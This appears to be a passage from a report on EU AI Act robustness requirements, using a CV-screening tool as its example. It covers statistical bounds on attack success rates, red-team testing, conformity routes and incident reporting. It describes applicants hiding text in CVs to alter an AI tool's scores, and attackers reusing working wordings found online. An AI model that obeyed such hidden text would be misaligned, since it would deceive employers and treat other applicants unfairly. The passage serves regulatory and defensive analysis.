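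A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, whereas a failed one proves much less. Suppose the company picks 300 hidden texts at random from a large collection and none of them changes a score. If a share *p* of the collection works, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

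If 2% of the texts worked, the company would see such a clean result only about 0.2% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper bound on the success rate, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. Even a rate of 1% may be too high, because with 40 such CVs a month, one would succeed every two or three months.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 texts were rewordings of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea always succeeded or failed together, the test would count as only ten attempts and the upper bound would be 26%. Repeating the test until the tool passes is also misleading. If the company tries ten versions of the tool and 1% of attacks work against each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version withstands all 300 attempts.

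The largest problem is that an attacker doesn't choose at random. Suppose 100 of a million possible wordings work. A random test of 300 has only a 3% chance of finding any of them, but an applicant who copies a working text from a forum succeeds at the first attempt. The 1% bound therefore applies to the share of wordings in the collection that work, not to the chance that a determined attacker succeeds. Many published defences looked almost perfect against fixed attacks and then failed against adaptive ones.

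A test result is more informative when the provider also describes the attackers. If a provider reports that five experienced testers who knew the system prompt found nothing in three weeks, a regulator can see what kind of attacker the tool withstood. A better team might still succeed in a day, so the provider should treat the result as a minimum estimate of what attackers can do. The draft has clauses on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and on red-team testing, in which people play the attacker.

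Random tests are better suited to accidental faults, such as smudges from a bad scanner, because no attacker is choosing the worst case. If 300 scans that resemble real ones cause no serious errors, the 1% bound is a reasonable estimate for similar scans.

### Other routes to conformity

Standards are voluntary. A provider can instead submit its own evidence that it meets Article 15, but it then gets no presumption of conformity and has to persuade the regulator of each point.

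Under Article 42(2), the company can instead use a certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act to show compliance with the parts of Article 15 that the certificate covers. The first scheme under that law, EUCC, certifies products such as chips and smart cards. A certified chip could help the company show that it protects its signing keys, but not that the tool resists hidden text.

A provider can also use the Cyber Resilience Act to show that security is adequate. Under Article 12 of that law, the product and the provider's processes must satisfy the law's own requirements, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. Because of this last condition, the provider can't ignore poisoning or evasion.

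This route also depends on how the company sells the tool. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that an employer installs, along with any server the software needs to work. The Act generally does not cover a service that employers use only through a web page. The CV company would therefore have to check that the Act applies before relying on it.

The main product requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply from December 2027. In August, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported that ETSI had submitted 17 supporting standards for approval. The first European standard for the Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

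### Reporting what went wrong

Evidence gathered before the sale can turn out to be wrong, so both laws also require incident reports. Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reports of severe security incidents and of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* sets out the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting deadlines.

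| | AI Act, Article 73 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 15 days of learning of the incident, 10 if someone died, or 2 in the most urgent cases | Early warning within 24 hours |
| Later reports | Results of the provider's investigation | Fuller notification within 72 hours, then a final report |
| Relevant date for the CV tool | In effect, 2 December 2027 | 11 September 2026, if the law covers the tool |

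The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 73. But the article applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify recruitment tools as high-risk apply only from December 2027.

Reporting duties depend on the harm caused under the AI Act and on the security breach under the Cyber Resilience Act. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the CV tool but changes no scores, the company may have to report it only under the Cyber Resilience Act. If a software bug gives a zero to every applicant over 50, the company may have to report a breach of discrimination law under the AI Act, even though nobody attacked the tool. An intruder who lowers those applicants' scores on purpose could trigger both duties. In November 2026, Arthur Cox reported that EU governments had agreed a position on simplifying the rules for cyber incident reports, so some of this overlap may disappear.

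A problem can be reported only if someone notices it. Rejected applicants rarely know what score the tool gave them, and an employer sees only a shortlist. The company therefore needs logs and repeated checks that would reveal problems.

### Whether the criteria mean enough

Critics can fairly call the criteria vague. The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal, but the clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with several others, which leaves little room to set numerical limits for each kind of system. Two providers could follow the same steps, and one could accept an attack success rate of 0.1% while the other accepts 10%.

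The best argument against setting a single maximum attack success rate in law is that it would be wrong for most systems. A rate of 1% might be tolerable for a tool whose scores a recruiter always checks, and intolerable for one that adjusts doses of medicine. New attacks would also make a fixed list of tests obsolete. Although this justifies leaving the number out of the law, the company still has to put one in its own file, with reasons, because a regulator can challenge a 2% limit but can do little with the word "appropriate".

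A more serious objection is that providers largely assess themselves. For recruitment systems, Article 43 requires an internal check that involves no outside body. The provider chooses who attacks the system in testing, which tests to run and what counts as a pass, and it earns nothing from the system until it passes.

Supporters of self-assessment can reply that authorities may demand the documentation and training data later, and that false claims carry penalties. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover. For small companies the lower figure is the maximum, so a company with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. Mondaq reports that Italy went further in September 2026 and introduced criminal penalties for some failures to adopt required safeguards in high-risk systems. An outside assessor would also cost money and might only work through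 the same checklist.

These replies are weaker for security than for visible defects. Authorities usually step in after someone complains, and applicants who can't see that their scores are wrong are unlikely to complain. A reasonable compromise would be an outside test of the few risks that matter most. The company could hire independent testers to check for hidden text and leave the formatting test to its own staff.

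A complaint to the European Ombudsman argues that the AI standards involve broader choices about safety and fundamental rights, yet the Commission has not required the drafting committee to publish its members' names and the interests they represent. The committee's minutes are not public either. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the issue with the Commission on 27 November. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members objected to the faster procedure because it could undermine consensus.

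Supporters of the faster procedure point to the public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any interested party in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body. The Commission's review is a further check. But an enquiry is a limited safeguard if comments can be left for the next version, and DIN charges at least €149.80 for a copy of the draft.
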